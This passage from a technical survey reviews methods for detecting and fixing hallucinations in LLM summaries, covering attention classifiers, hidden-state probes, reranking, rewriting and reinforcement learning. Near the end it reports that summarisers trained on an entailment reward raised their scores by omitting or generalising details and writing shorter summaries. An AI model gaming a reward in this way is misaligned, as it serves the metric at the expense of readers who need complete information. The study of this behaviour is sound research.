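| Hidden states, layer 28 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 47.1 |

Ordinary greedy decoding scored 49.0%. With eight-token pieces, Lookback Lens cut the number of hallucinated summaries from 510 to 414. In one case, greedy decoding gave a sum, "$100m (£64m)", that was not in the article, and the classifier gave low scores to continuations that the article did not support.

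The text checker did at least as well as Lookback Lens at every length. The early HHEM is an entailment model with only 86 million parameters, but it had trained on about 731,000 labelled examples. Lookback Lens trained on only 1,000 summaries. An entailment model of the same size as HHEM that trained on those 1,000 summaries scored 44.1%, below greedy decoding. In this experiment, the advantage of using attention was that it needed little training data.

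HHEM steered the model surprisingly well given how badly it did at detection, but the two tasks differ. The detection measure, AUROC, compares windows from different summaries, while steering only requires ranking eight continuations of the same text.

The greedy baseline generated a single summary, while the guided version chose from eight samples at every step. Extra samples alone can't explain the gain, because using the hidden-state classifiers to choose from eight samples produced no gain. But the comparison doesn't test whether a simpler use of the same computing time would do as well, such as generating eight complete summaries and keeping the one a checker scores highest.

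Selection also fails when all eight continuations are bad, as they probably would be after "said spokesman".

#### Moving to a larger model

A classifier trained on one model's heads can't be used directly on another model. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 1,600 heads, while the smaller model used to train the classifier has 1,024. Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear formula that estimates the smaller model's ratios from the larger one's. With the original classifier, the larger model's XSum score rose from 52.9% to 56.1%. HHEM, which needs no conversion because it reads only text, raised it to 59.6%. When the task changed as well as the model, Lookback Lens brought no significant improvement.

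### GAME: changing the attention directly

Sampling eight continuations for every one kept is slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, use a lookback classifier to decide when to intervene, then change the model's attention and let it try again. They call the method GAME. It also works in pieces of eight tokens:

1. The model writes a piece as usual, and the classifier scores it.
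2. If the score is above a threshold, the program keeps the piece.
3. If not, the program works out for each head whether more attention to the source would raise or lower the score.
4. It adjusts the heads accordingly, and the model rewrites the piece.
5. If no attempt passes, the program keeps the one with the highest score.

The adjustment happens before a head's raw scores $s$ become weights that add up to 1:

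$$\boldsymbol{\alpha} = \text{softmax}(s + \eta\,\Delta\,b)$$

The strength of the edit is $\eta$, and $\Delta$ is 1, 0 or −1 for each head. The bias $b$ gives the $i$-th token a boost of $1/i$. Because the classifier is linear, any nonzero $\Delta$ has the same sign as the head's weight in $\mathbf{w}$, so whenever the program edits a given head, it pushes it in the same direction.

Pushing all the heads towards the source works less well than pushing them in separate directions. On XSum, with Llama 2, a uniform push raised the share of summaries without hallucinations from 49.0% to 53.9%, while separate directions raised it to 59.0%. GAME took 2.69 seconds per summary, and Lookback Lens took 18.93.

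Strong edits break the model. In an early test that pushed every head, ROUGE-1 rose from 24.0 to 24.2 at $\eta = 1$ but fell to 8.3 at $\eta = 5$. Wang and colleagues report that the full method also produced nonsense above $\eta = 2$. Too strict a threshold also does harm, because the model then rewrites pieces that were fine.

The formula for $b$ is also a strange way to direct attention to a document. The first token gets a boost of 1, the tenth 0.1 and the hundredth 0.01, so the extra weight is concentrated at the beginning of the prompt. That may suit news articles, which put the main facts first. An equal boost for every source token reached only 54.3% on XSum.

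The large gain did not carry over to other settings:

| | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2 with GAME | Phi-3-mini, ordinary | Phi-3-mini with GAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (%) | 49.0 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 52.3 |
| CNN/DM (%) | 21.4 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 22.5 |

With 1,000 articles per test, the three smaller gains could be due to chance. Phi-3-mini used the classifier trained on Llama 2, and there is no reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in two unrelated models. The CNN/DM scores are also puzzlingly low, since GPT-4o passed 49.6% of Llama 2's CNN/DM summaries in the Lookback Lens study. The set-up or the judging must have differed, so the absolute figures are hard to trust.

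### Probes for invented names and dates

Attention shows where the model took its information from, and hidden states may show whether the model recognises what it has just written. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag invented people, dates, places and citations as soon as they appear in a long answer.

The researchers asked models thousands of questions that call for many specific details, such as a question about the background of a famous court case. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for every entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted entities in the last two groups as hallucinated.

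These labels contain many mistakes. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84%. In a test with planted errors, the procedure caught 729 of 904 (81%) but also flagged 16% of the unaltered entities. A probe trained on such labels may repeat some of their errors, and the test labels came from the same procedure.

#### The span-max loss

The probe gives each token $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to a hallucinated entity. Training it is difficult because each label covers a whole phrase, even if only part of the phrase is wrong. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is false. Training the probe to flag every token in the phrase would teach it to treat "born" and "in" as suspicious.

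The solution is to combine two penalties, using the standard penalty for a wrong probability, binary cross-entropy (BCE):

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \text{BCE}\!\left(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\right)$$

The first sum covers all tokens, where $y_i = 1$ for tokens in a hallucinated phrase and $w_i$ gives tokens in any labelled phrase ten times the usual weight. The second sum uses only the highest-scoring token in each labelled phrase $s$. Suppose a hallucinated phrase contains "born" and "02", which the probe scores 0.1 and 0.9. The token-by-token penalty for "born" is $-\log 0.1$, or 2.3, although the word is harmless. The penalty for the whole phrase is $-\log 0.9$, or 0.1, because one high-scoring token is enough. For a correct phrase, the penalty is low only if every token scores low.

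Training starts with $\omega = 0$, since the token-by-token penalty gives the probe more to learn from, and gradually raises it to 1.

#### How well the probes detect inventions

Obeso and colleagues compared a plain linear probe with one that also trains small additions to the model's own layers, a technique called LoRA. They also tested semantic entropy, which makes the model write the next few words ten times, groups the versions by meaning and measures how much they disagree. These are results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters:

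| Detector | AUROC | Inventions caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% |

At these rates, if an answer has 50 names and dates and five are invented, the best probe would flag about four of the invented ones and four or five of the correct ones. That could help a person decide what to look up, but it is too imprecise for deleting names automatically.

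Using LoRA for detection also changes the model. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, an unrestricted version lowered the model's score on a general knowledge exam from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities prevented the drop and barely affected detection.

Asking the two Llama models whether a sentence in their own long answer contained a hallucination was much less effective, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68. The hidden states evidently contain information that the models don't use when they answer this question.

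The probes also worked on text that other models had written, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. A probe in one model can't detect another model's uncertainty, so it must be responding to the text itself, probably to whether the model processing the text learned those names and facts in training. Probes in larger models did better, which fits this explanation because larger models learn more facts.

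#### Stopping when the score is high

A program can use the probe to stop an answer partway. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the program stopped Llama 3.3 as soon as the probe scored any token above 0.5 and replaced the answer with "I don't know". The model's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%.

Multiplying these figures shows what happened to all the questions. The percentages below follow from the published results for each model:

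| Model | Right, no probe | Right, with probe | Wrong, no probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 21.2 | 9.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 5.4 | 2.1 | 54.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 4.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 9.9 |

The probe removed more than 80% of the wrong answers in every case, but it also removed about half of the right ones, and more than half for Gemma and Qwen. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for practical use. It might be acceptable where a wrong answer is dangerous and a person can look up what the model leaves unanswered. SimpleQA is also a hard test. Without the probe, at least 72% of the answers each model gave were wrong.

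#### Truth in the world, not support in the source

The labels came from web searches, so these probes test whether an entity is factually correct in the real world. In the clinic summary, a good probe should accept "England" because it is true. It might flag Mark Hill as an unfamiliar spokesman. But "90 patients" contradicts only the clinic report, so nothing the model learned in training could show that the number is wrong.

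The probe could also make the reverse error and flag details that the summary copied correctly from its source. In the album example, it could flag "1988". It might also flag Dr Anna Reed, whom the model has never encountered outside the report. The hidden state might indicate that her name was copied from the prompt, but the published tests don't establish whether it does, because they used questions without source documents. Obeso and colleagues state that they did not target contradictions of a supplied text.

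A probe can learn to detect unsupported content if it is trained on labels that show whether each piece of content is supported, as the hidden-state classifiers in the Lookback Lens study were. Those classifiers worked on one task but failed when used to steer summaries from another dataset.

### Newer detectors and self-checking decoders

#### TokenHD

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, also score every token, but their detector, TokenHD, uses only the finished text, not the internal signals of the model that wrote it. It looks for mistakes in mathematical reasoning. They had four language models mark the errors in GPT-4o mini's solutions and combined the marks in a vote that gave more weight to the more reliable models. They then trained small Qwen3 models to predict the result.

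On a set of 500 maths problems, the smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 63.6 for finding the wrong tokens in flawed solutions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times larger, scored 55.1, and o4-mini scored 71.4. GPT-5 and o3 produced the reference labels, so the scores measure agreement with those two models.

The 8-billion-parameter detector also worked well on science and finance questions, and on maths solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Qwen2.5 model. Its scores fell sharply on code and on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash:

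| Solutions checked | Trained on GPT-4o mini's maths only | Trained on maths and code from both models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, maths | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 49.4 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, maths | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 22.4 | 68.2 |

Extra training solved the problem for code but hardly helped with Gemini's maths. TokenHD doesn't check whether a document supports a claim, and a detector for summaries would need its own training data. TokenHD's results do show that a small model can locate errors token by token without access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the text.

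#### Token-Guard

Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, built a decoder that checks its own hidden states as it writes, with no trained classifier. Each candidate token gets the score

$$0.6 \times \cos(h, \bar{h}) + 0.4 \times P$$

where $P$ is the token's probability, $h$ is its hidden state, and $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far. The cosine measures how similar the two are, with 1 as the maximum. The program drops tokens that score below 0.4. It then scores longer segments, rewrites the weakest token in a doubtful segment along with its neighbours, and finally combines segments into an answer. If the result still scores badly, it replies that it cannot answer.

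Only the first token's score involves a comparison with the source. After that, $\bar{h}$ comes from the model's own text, so a token scores well mainly by fitting what the model has already written. If "Mark" has a probability of 0.67 and a similarity of 0.7 to the preceding text, its score is 0.69, well above the limit. Any token with a similarity of at least 0.67 passes, however improbable it is. The segment score includes similarity to the source, but with a weight of only 0.2, and "nine patients" may be about as similar to the clinic report as "40 patients".

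The reported gains are nevertheless large. On seven sets of questions, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had an average F1 of 28.3 with ordinary decoding, 34.7 with the best rival method and 51.0 with Token-Guard. F1 measures the words an answer shares with a reference answer, not how much of its content is unsupported. It also gives no credit for declining to answer. In one example, the model was asked how many yards a footballer had scored. With three of the rival methods, it replied that the passage lacked the information to say, and each of those replies got zero.

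Part of the improvement comes from the instructions in the prompt, which set out the answer format for each dataset. Without them, average F1 on two of the datasets fell from 56.2 to 43.9. Removing the token check lowered it further, to 37.3.

Token-Guard's results on RAGTruth depended on the size of the model. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama, Token-Guard scored 15.7, while asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 32.7. With 13 billion parameters, Token-Guard scored 33.1 and step-by-step reasoning 32.3. Across four datasets, Token-Guard took an average of 113 seconds per question, compared with about 10 for step-by-step reasoning.

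### What attention, hidden states and text can each detect

Attention can show that a model is ignoring its source, but a model can also attend to the right words and misreport them. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) tested this difference by applying the same kind of measure to translations and summaries. The measure compares the model's attention over the source with a perfectly even spread.

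The measure detected translations unrelated to the original sentence very well, with an AUROC of 0.94. In these translations, the model's attention stayed on a few source tokens, whereas in correct translations it moved through the sentence. For translations only partly detached from the source, the AUROC fell to 0.63.

The detector was barely useful on summaries. Its balanced accuracy averaged 57.4%, compared with 72.1% for MiniCheck, which checks the text itself. Even the 57.4% is inflated, because Onyshchuk and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same summaries they tested. When they trained a classifier on these attention measures from CNN/DM and tested it on XSum, it scored 44.2%, worse than guessing.

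Their explanation is that most bad summaries misuse the source instead of ignoring it. A model that writes "The clinic treated nine patients" has probably attended to "nine" in the report, but attention alone doesn't show that nine is the number of patients who dropped out.

The experiment may still understate how useful attention is. The detector averaged all the heads in a layer, although Lookback Lens found that some heads should attend to the source and others to the new text. The attention also came from a small model, T5, as it read summaries that other systems had written. Chuang and colleagues expected attention to be more informative when it comes from the model that wrote the text.

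| Signal | What it can show | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The model is relying on its own text | "Nine patients treated", where the number is in the source but misused |
| Hidden states, trained on web-checked labels | A name or date is unfamiliar or false | "90 patients", which only the source contradicts |
| Text compared with the source | The source doesn't support the statement | Errors that reuse much of the source's wording |

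Internal signals have less of a speed advantage over text checkers than they did in 2024, because PrefixNLI can score an unfinished sentence at every token. For an invented name such as Mark Hill, a plain search of the source takes even less compute. Methods that read attention or hidden states also need access to the model's internals, whereas a text checker can judge any model's output.

Attention can give an earlier signal than a probe on hidden states. The probe scores a token only after the model has chosen it, so the program must hold the token back or delete it. The attention weights for a step exist before the model chooses the token. They might indicate that any choice is likely to be wrong, as after "said spokesman", but they can't show which candidate is wrong. Lookback Lens and GAME both wait until eight tokens are complete. As a next step, Wang and colleagues propose predicting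 trouble before the model writes anything. Onyshchuk and colleagues found some support for this in translation, where the attention pattern of detached outputs was already abnormal at the first token.

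## What can be done with a summary that fails a check?

Once a finished summary fails a check, a program can choose a different summary, delete or rewrite the words at fault, or pass the summary to a person. Developers can also use the checker's verdicts to train the model, which improves later summaries but not the current one. These are possible results for "Dr Anna Reed's trial at the Leeds clinic in England treated 90 patients, said spokesman Mark Hill":

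| Response | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Pick another candidate | "The Leeds clinic treated 40 patients, a spokesman said." This is better, but still wrong if no candidate is clean. |
| Delete the flagged words | "Dr Anna Reed's trial at the Leeds clinic treated patients." |
| Rewrite them | "Dr Anna Reed's trial at the Leeds clinic treated 40 patients." |
| Send it to a person | An editor corrects the number, removes Mr Hill and perhaps keeps "in England". |
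| Train the model | The rewritten summary becomes an example of a good output, and the original an example of a bad one. |

### Picking another candidate

A checker can rank the candidates from beam search and keep the best, as Herman does for quantities. Falke and colleagues tried this in 2019 with their five entailment models. Crowdworkers labeled five candidate summaries for each of 200 CNN/DM articles as correct or incorrect. Ranking could make a difference for the 107 articles that had both kinds.

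| What ranked the candidates | Incorrect first choices (%) | Errors fixed | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summariser itself | 42.1 | | |
| Random order | 50.7 | 16 | 26 |
| DA | 51.4 | 13 | 23 |
| SSE | 45.8 | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3 | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3 | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0 | 25 | 10 |

Two of the entailment models made the results worse, and two barely helped. BERT did much better but wasn't available in time for the final test. That test used ESIM to choose among all 100 beam candidates for each of 100 new articles. The number of incorrect summaries rose from 26 to 29, which could be chance but is clearly not an improvement.

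The size of the candidate pool may have contributed. Suppose one candidate in 50 is bad but gets a near-perfect score by mistake. If such mistakes are independent, about 10% of sets of five contain at least one, compared with 87% of sets of 100. A larger pool therefore helps only if the checker rarely makes this mistake.

Changing the summariser would have helped more than reranking did. An older system that copied more of the article got only 8% of its summaries wrong.

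Entailment models soon improved. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (Barrantes, 2020) reported significantly higher accuracy on the same ranking task after training on a newer entailment dataset. *Improving Consistency for Text Summarization with Energy Functions* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues) trained a scorer together with the summariser and used it to rerank candidate summaries. On CNN/DM, the score from FEQA, a question-based checker, rose from 18.1 to 41.9, but on XSum it rose only from 29.1 to 30.3. The human-written CNN/DM highlights scored 30.9, so the 41.9 probably reflects something besides accuracy.

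#### Adding agreement between candidates

A more recent method also considers whether the model's other summaries agree with a candidate. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, generate 16 candidates for each article and another 64 summaries for comparison. One checker scores each candidate against the source. An entailment-based measure called MENLI then compares the candidate with each of the 64 summaries, and the program averages the results. The final score is

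$$0.75\,Z(\text{agreement}) + 0.25\,Z(\text{support from the source})$$

where $Z$ puts the two scores on the same scale. If most of the 64 summaries give 40 patients, a candidate with 90 gets a low agreement score. An error that the model makes nearly every time would do well, as "in England" might.

The researchers first tested the method on randomly sampled summaries by BART and two similar models. When a checker called FENICE supplied the source score, the average score from a separate checker, FIZZ, rose from 39.4 to 52.4 on CNN/DM and from 16.9 to 27.8 on XSum. Reranking with FENICE alone raised the FIZZ scores slightly more, to 55.8 and 28.8, so this improvement came from checking the source. Agreement mainly raised scores from MENLI, the measure used to calculate agreement.

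The benefit was less clear when the candidates came from a form of beam search. On CNN/DM, the FIZZ score fell from 68.4 to 65.9. Crowdworkers rated BART's summaries of 50 articles on a scale from 1 to 5. The reranked summaries scored 4.87 for factuality and 4.30 for informativeness, compared with 4.79 and 4.19 for the originals. The originals were already so close to 5 that there was little room for improvement. A good checker can therefore pick better summaries from random samples, but on CNN/DM ordinary beam search may be nearly as good. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it requires 80 summaries and 1,024 comparisons per article.

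### Rewriting the flagged words

A rewrite can correct an error that every candidate summary shares. The simplest approach is to give a language model the checker's reasons and ask for a new version. In *DCR-Consistency* (2024), between 87% and 98% of the failed texts from three sets of summaries passed after one such rewrite. The same checker judged the texts before and after the rewrite, so these figures don't show how many undetected errors remained.

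#### AgenticSum

Hospitals are an obvious use for such systems because an invented diagnosis or drug can harm a patient. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, built one that needs no additional training. It works in five steps:

1. A filter keeps the sentences of the clinical note that seem most important.
2. A language model drafts a summary from those sentences.
3. A detector examines each sentence of the draft.
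4. The model rewrites the flagged sentences.
5. A supervising program decides whether to repeat steps 3 and 4.

The detector combines two signals. The first, AURA, is the share of the model's attention that goes to the source as it writes a token, averaged over all $H$ attention heads:

$$\text{AURA} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\text{attention of head } h \text{ to the source}}{\text{total attention of head } h}$$

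The program averages this over the sentence to get its AURA score. For the second signal, a model is prompted to judge whether the source explicitly states what the sentence says, without using inference or medical knowledge. A sentence fails if its AURA score is below a threshold or the model labels it unsupported. The second signal should catch errors that attention misses, such as "90 patients".

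AURA treats all heads alike, although Lookback Lens worked well only when it could give some heads negative weights. A more basic problem is that the filter's published formula gives every sentence a score of exactly 1. It adds up the attention weights within a sentence and divides by the number of heads times the number of tokens, but each token's weights add up to 1 in every head. The code presumably calculates something different.

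The stopping rule can also leave errors in place. The loop ends when a round flags no new sentences compared with the previous round. If the rewrite leaves the error "90 patients" unchanged, the detector flags the same sentence again and the program stops. The rewriting step also receives only the filtered note, so it can't restore a fact that the filter removed.

Piya and Beheshti tested AgenticSum on hospital notes from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records, and on conversations between doctors and patients. A small Llama model scored the summaries from 1 to 5, with a lower score meaning less hallucination. On the hospital notes, the hallucination score fell from 2.11 for the unaided 3-billion-parameter model to 1.88 with AgenticSum, while completeness rose from 3.25 to 3.43. On the conversations, the hallucination score fell from 2.20 to 2.08. These changes are modest, and the model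 that scored them was small.

A survey of 23 people gave much larger differences:

| Type of note | Hallucination severity, ordinary draft | After AgenticSum |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 3.74 | 1.91 |
| Heart and lung | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Cancer | 4.13 | 1.96 |

This evaluation covers only one note of each type, and every draft was known to contain hallucinations. The raters saw an improvement in these three cases, but the results don't show how often the system improves a summary. The raters were also not a panel of clinicians. Four had a basic medical degree, and another four had doctorates of various kinds, which may have included medical ones.

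#### Revising with a detector, then training on the revisions

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) tested systems that turn a hospital's account of a patient's stay into a plain summary for the patient. Clinicians counted the errors in each summary without knowing which system had written it.

A detector tags doubtful words in the summary, and the model corrects or removes them. This repeats until the detector finds nothing more or reaches a fixed limit. The detector is either MedCAT, which matches medical terms in the summary with those in the source, or a language model with a prompt based on guidelines called MedAlign.

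Each revision also provides training data without human labelling. The researchers treated the revised summary as better than the original and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better text more probable relative to the worse one. The trained model then writes its summaries in one pass, with no detector. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with the clinicians' quality ratings on a scale where higher is better:

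| Method | Hallucinations | Of these, contradictions | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 29 | 8 | 4.08 | 3.23 |
| Training on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 7 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 2 | 3.85 | 4.20 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 25 | 1 | 4.08 | 4.13 |
| Revision with the MedAlign prompt | 22 | 5 | 4.13 | 3.95 |
| Preference training with MedCAT | 15 | 8 | 4.40 | 3.90 |

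Training on clinicians' own summaries nearly doubled the errors. Clinicians draw on more than the hospital account when they write to a patient, so their summaries contain facts that the account lacks. Training on these summaries probably leads models to invent details, as training on XSum's references does.

The drop from 29 errors to 22 is small enough to be chance, but the drop to 15 is more convincing. All of that improvement was in unsupported additions, which fell from 21 to 7, while contradictions stayed at 8. A model trained this way might stop inventing Mark Hill but still write "90 patients". The MedCAT revisions contained only one contradiction, so the model evidently didn't learn all of their corrections from the preference pairs.

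The gains also varied between models. Preference training cut one clinician's count from 26 to 13 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 15 to 13 for a small Gemma model.

Relevance rose along with accuracy, so the revisions did more than delete content from the summaries. The revision prompt probably helped, because it included an instruction to add important facts the draft had missed, such as a key procedure or a discharge medication.

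### Sending it to a person

A person can decide whether an unsupported detail is acceptable, which no automatic rule does well. Piya and Beheshti point out that in clinical work, a responsible practitioner normally reviews and corrects a draft before releasing it. An automatic revision could come before that review instead of replacing it.

People also make mistakes when they check summaries. Falke and colleagues compared crowdworkers' labels with those of two researchers on 50 summaries. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, levelled off at 0.74 with nine workers per summary. At $0.20 per worker, checking one short news summary costs $1.80.

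People who read only the summaries that a checker flags will miss the errors in the summaries it passes, so they should also read a sample of those.

### Using the checker's score as a reward

A model can also learn directly from a checker's scores through reinforcement learning. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) started with a summariser trained on XSum. They used an entailment model to estimate the probability that the article entailed each summary, and the logarithm of that probability was the reward. If "The Leeds clinic treated 90 patients" has an entailment probability of 0.04, its reward is about −3.2. The version with 40 patients, at 0.97, gets −0.03. A vaguer sentence, "The clinic treated patients", might have a probability of 0.99 and get −0.01, so this reward alone slightly favours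 leaving the number out.

To keep the model from drifting towards empty sentences, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the original summariser. The reward for a summary $y$ of a source $x$ is, in total,

$$(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailment} \mid x, y) + \alpha \log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for the summary and $\pi$ the new model's. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the new model closer to the original. These are the results for models with 11 billion parameters. People judged 100 summaries from each:

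| | Original | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the entailment model (%) | 63.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| Judged fully supported by people (%) | 27.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Judged to include the important information (%) | 61.6 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

With the weaker penalty, the pass rate rose by 31 percentage points and people's approval by 29, so most of the improvement was real. But the method was close to its limit, because the entailment model now rejected only 5% of summaries while people rejected 43%, and training can't correct errors that the reward doesn't detect.

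Most of the remaining errors were invented names, numbers, places and job titles. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish Ambassador. The entailment model passed most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on what it had learned in training. An LLM judge might do the same with "in England".

#### HARPO

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer reward that also covers writing quality. Its reward model, based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, marks unsupported passages and compares the writing with a reference text. If it marks no passages, the output gets 1 point plus a bonus for good writing. Otherwise, the output gets no bonus and loses points in proportion to the share of its text that is unsupported.

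In the clinic summary, "in England", "90" and "said spokesman Mark Hill" make up 36 of 98 characters, so the reward is −0.37. If only "90" were wrong, the reward would be −0.02, far below the 1 point for a clean summary. Adding the two scores could let good writing make up for an invented quotation. This rule prevents that as long as the reward model detects the quotation.

Training starts with about 95% creative-writing tasks and gradually shifts to 95% tasks that depend on a source. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the summary hallucination rate fell by more than 85%, and a creative-writing score rose from 17.0% to 27.5%.

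The reward model also measured the hallucination rate, which probably makes the reduction look larger than it was. It caught only 60.8% of the bad summaries in RAGTruth. Suppose a model writes 100 bad summaries and the reward model detects 61 of them. If training removes 85% of those 61 and none of the others, the measured reduction is 85%, but 48 bad summaries remain, so the real reduction is 52%. Yu and colleagues caution that a summary with nothing flagged may still contain hallucinations.

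Another option is to train without a learned checker. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses short artificial questions with answers that a simple program can verify. Clever wording is less likely to cause errors in such a program, but short answers are much easier to verify than summaries.

### What a faithful summary can leave out

When Roit and colleagues trained a summarizer for faithfulness, its summaries became shorter, partly because omitting a detail is an easy way to avoid getting it wrong. The researchers examined 60 summaries for which the entailment model's result changed during training, usually from failing to passing. In 27 of them, the summarizer had dropped a detail. One summary had reported two arrests "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy died at a water park, and the later version left out the suspected offence. In 13 others,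 the summarizer had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth".

That result came from using the stronger penalty with an 11-billion-parameter model. A 220-million-parameter model raised its reward more crudely, by writing summaries half as long as the references.

People judged that the larger model's summaries included the important information more often after training, even though the summaries were shorter. XSum may make this result more likely, because its original summaries contain so many invented details that removing some leaves more room for the main point.

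Pushing a model to be more complete can bring the errors back. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) reports that requiring models that write about images to cover more claims raised the share of objects mentioned from 50.2% to 57.8%, but hallucination rose from 10.3% to 25.9%.

#### Measuring coverage

A faithfulness score can't detect omissions, so it needs a second score beside it. One way is to list the important facts in the source, $K$, and count how many the summary conveys:

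$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\mathbb{1}[k \text{ is supported by the summary}]$$

This reverses the claim-by-claim check, because the facts come from the source and the checker looks for support in the summary. For the clinic report, the list might have five facts: the Leeds clinic treated patients, there were 40 patients, the treatment took place in March, Dr Anna Reed led the trial, and nine patients dropped out.

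| Summary | Faithfulness (strict) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 17% | 40% |
| "Dr Anna Reed led the trial." | 100% | 20% |
| "The Leeds clinic treated 40 patients. Dr Anna Reed led the trial." | 100% | 60% |
| The whole report, copied | 100% | 100% |

The second summary is what remains after a program deletes everything in the original that a strict checker doubts. It contains no errors, but a reader learns nothing about the patients, and its coverage is half that of the faulty original. The last row shows why coverage also needs a limit on length.

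Someone must decide which facts belong on the list. A hospital might require every drug and procedure, and count a missing dose as more serious than a missing date. Checkers also make mistakes when looking for missing facts, so a person should verify a sample of the facts marked as missing.

Some papers use "coverage" differently. Roit and colleagues use it for the share of a summary's words that also occur in the source, so "Dr Anna Reed led the trial" would score 100%. Their coverage rose from 69% to 75% as their summaries became shorter.
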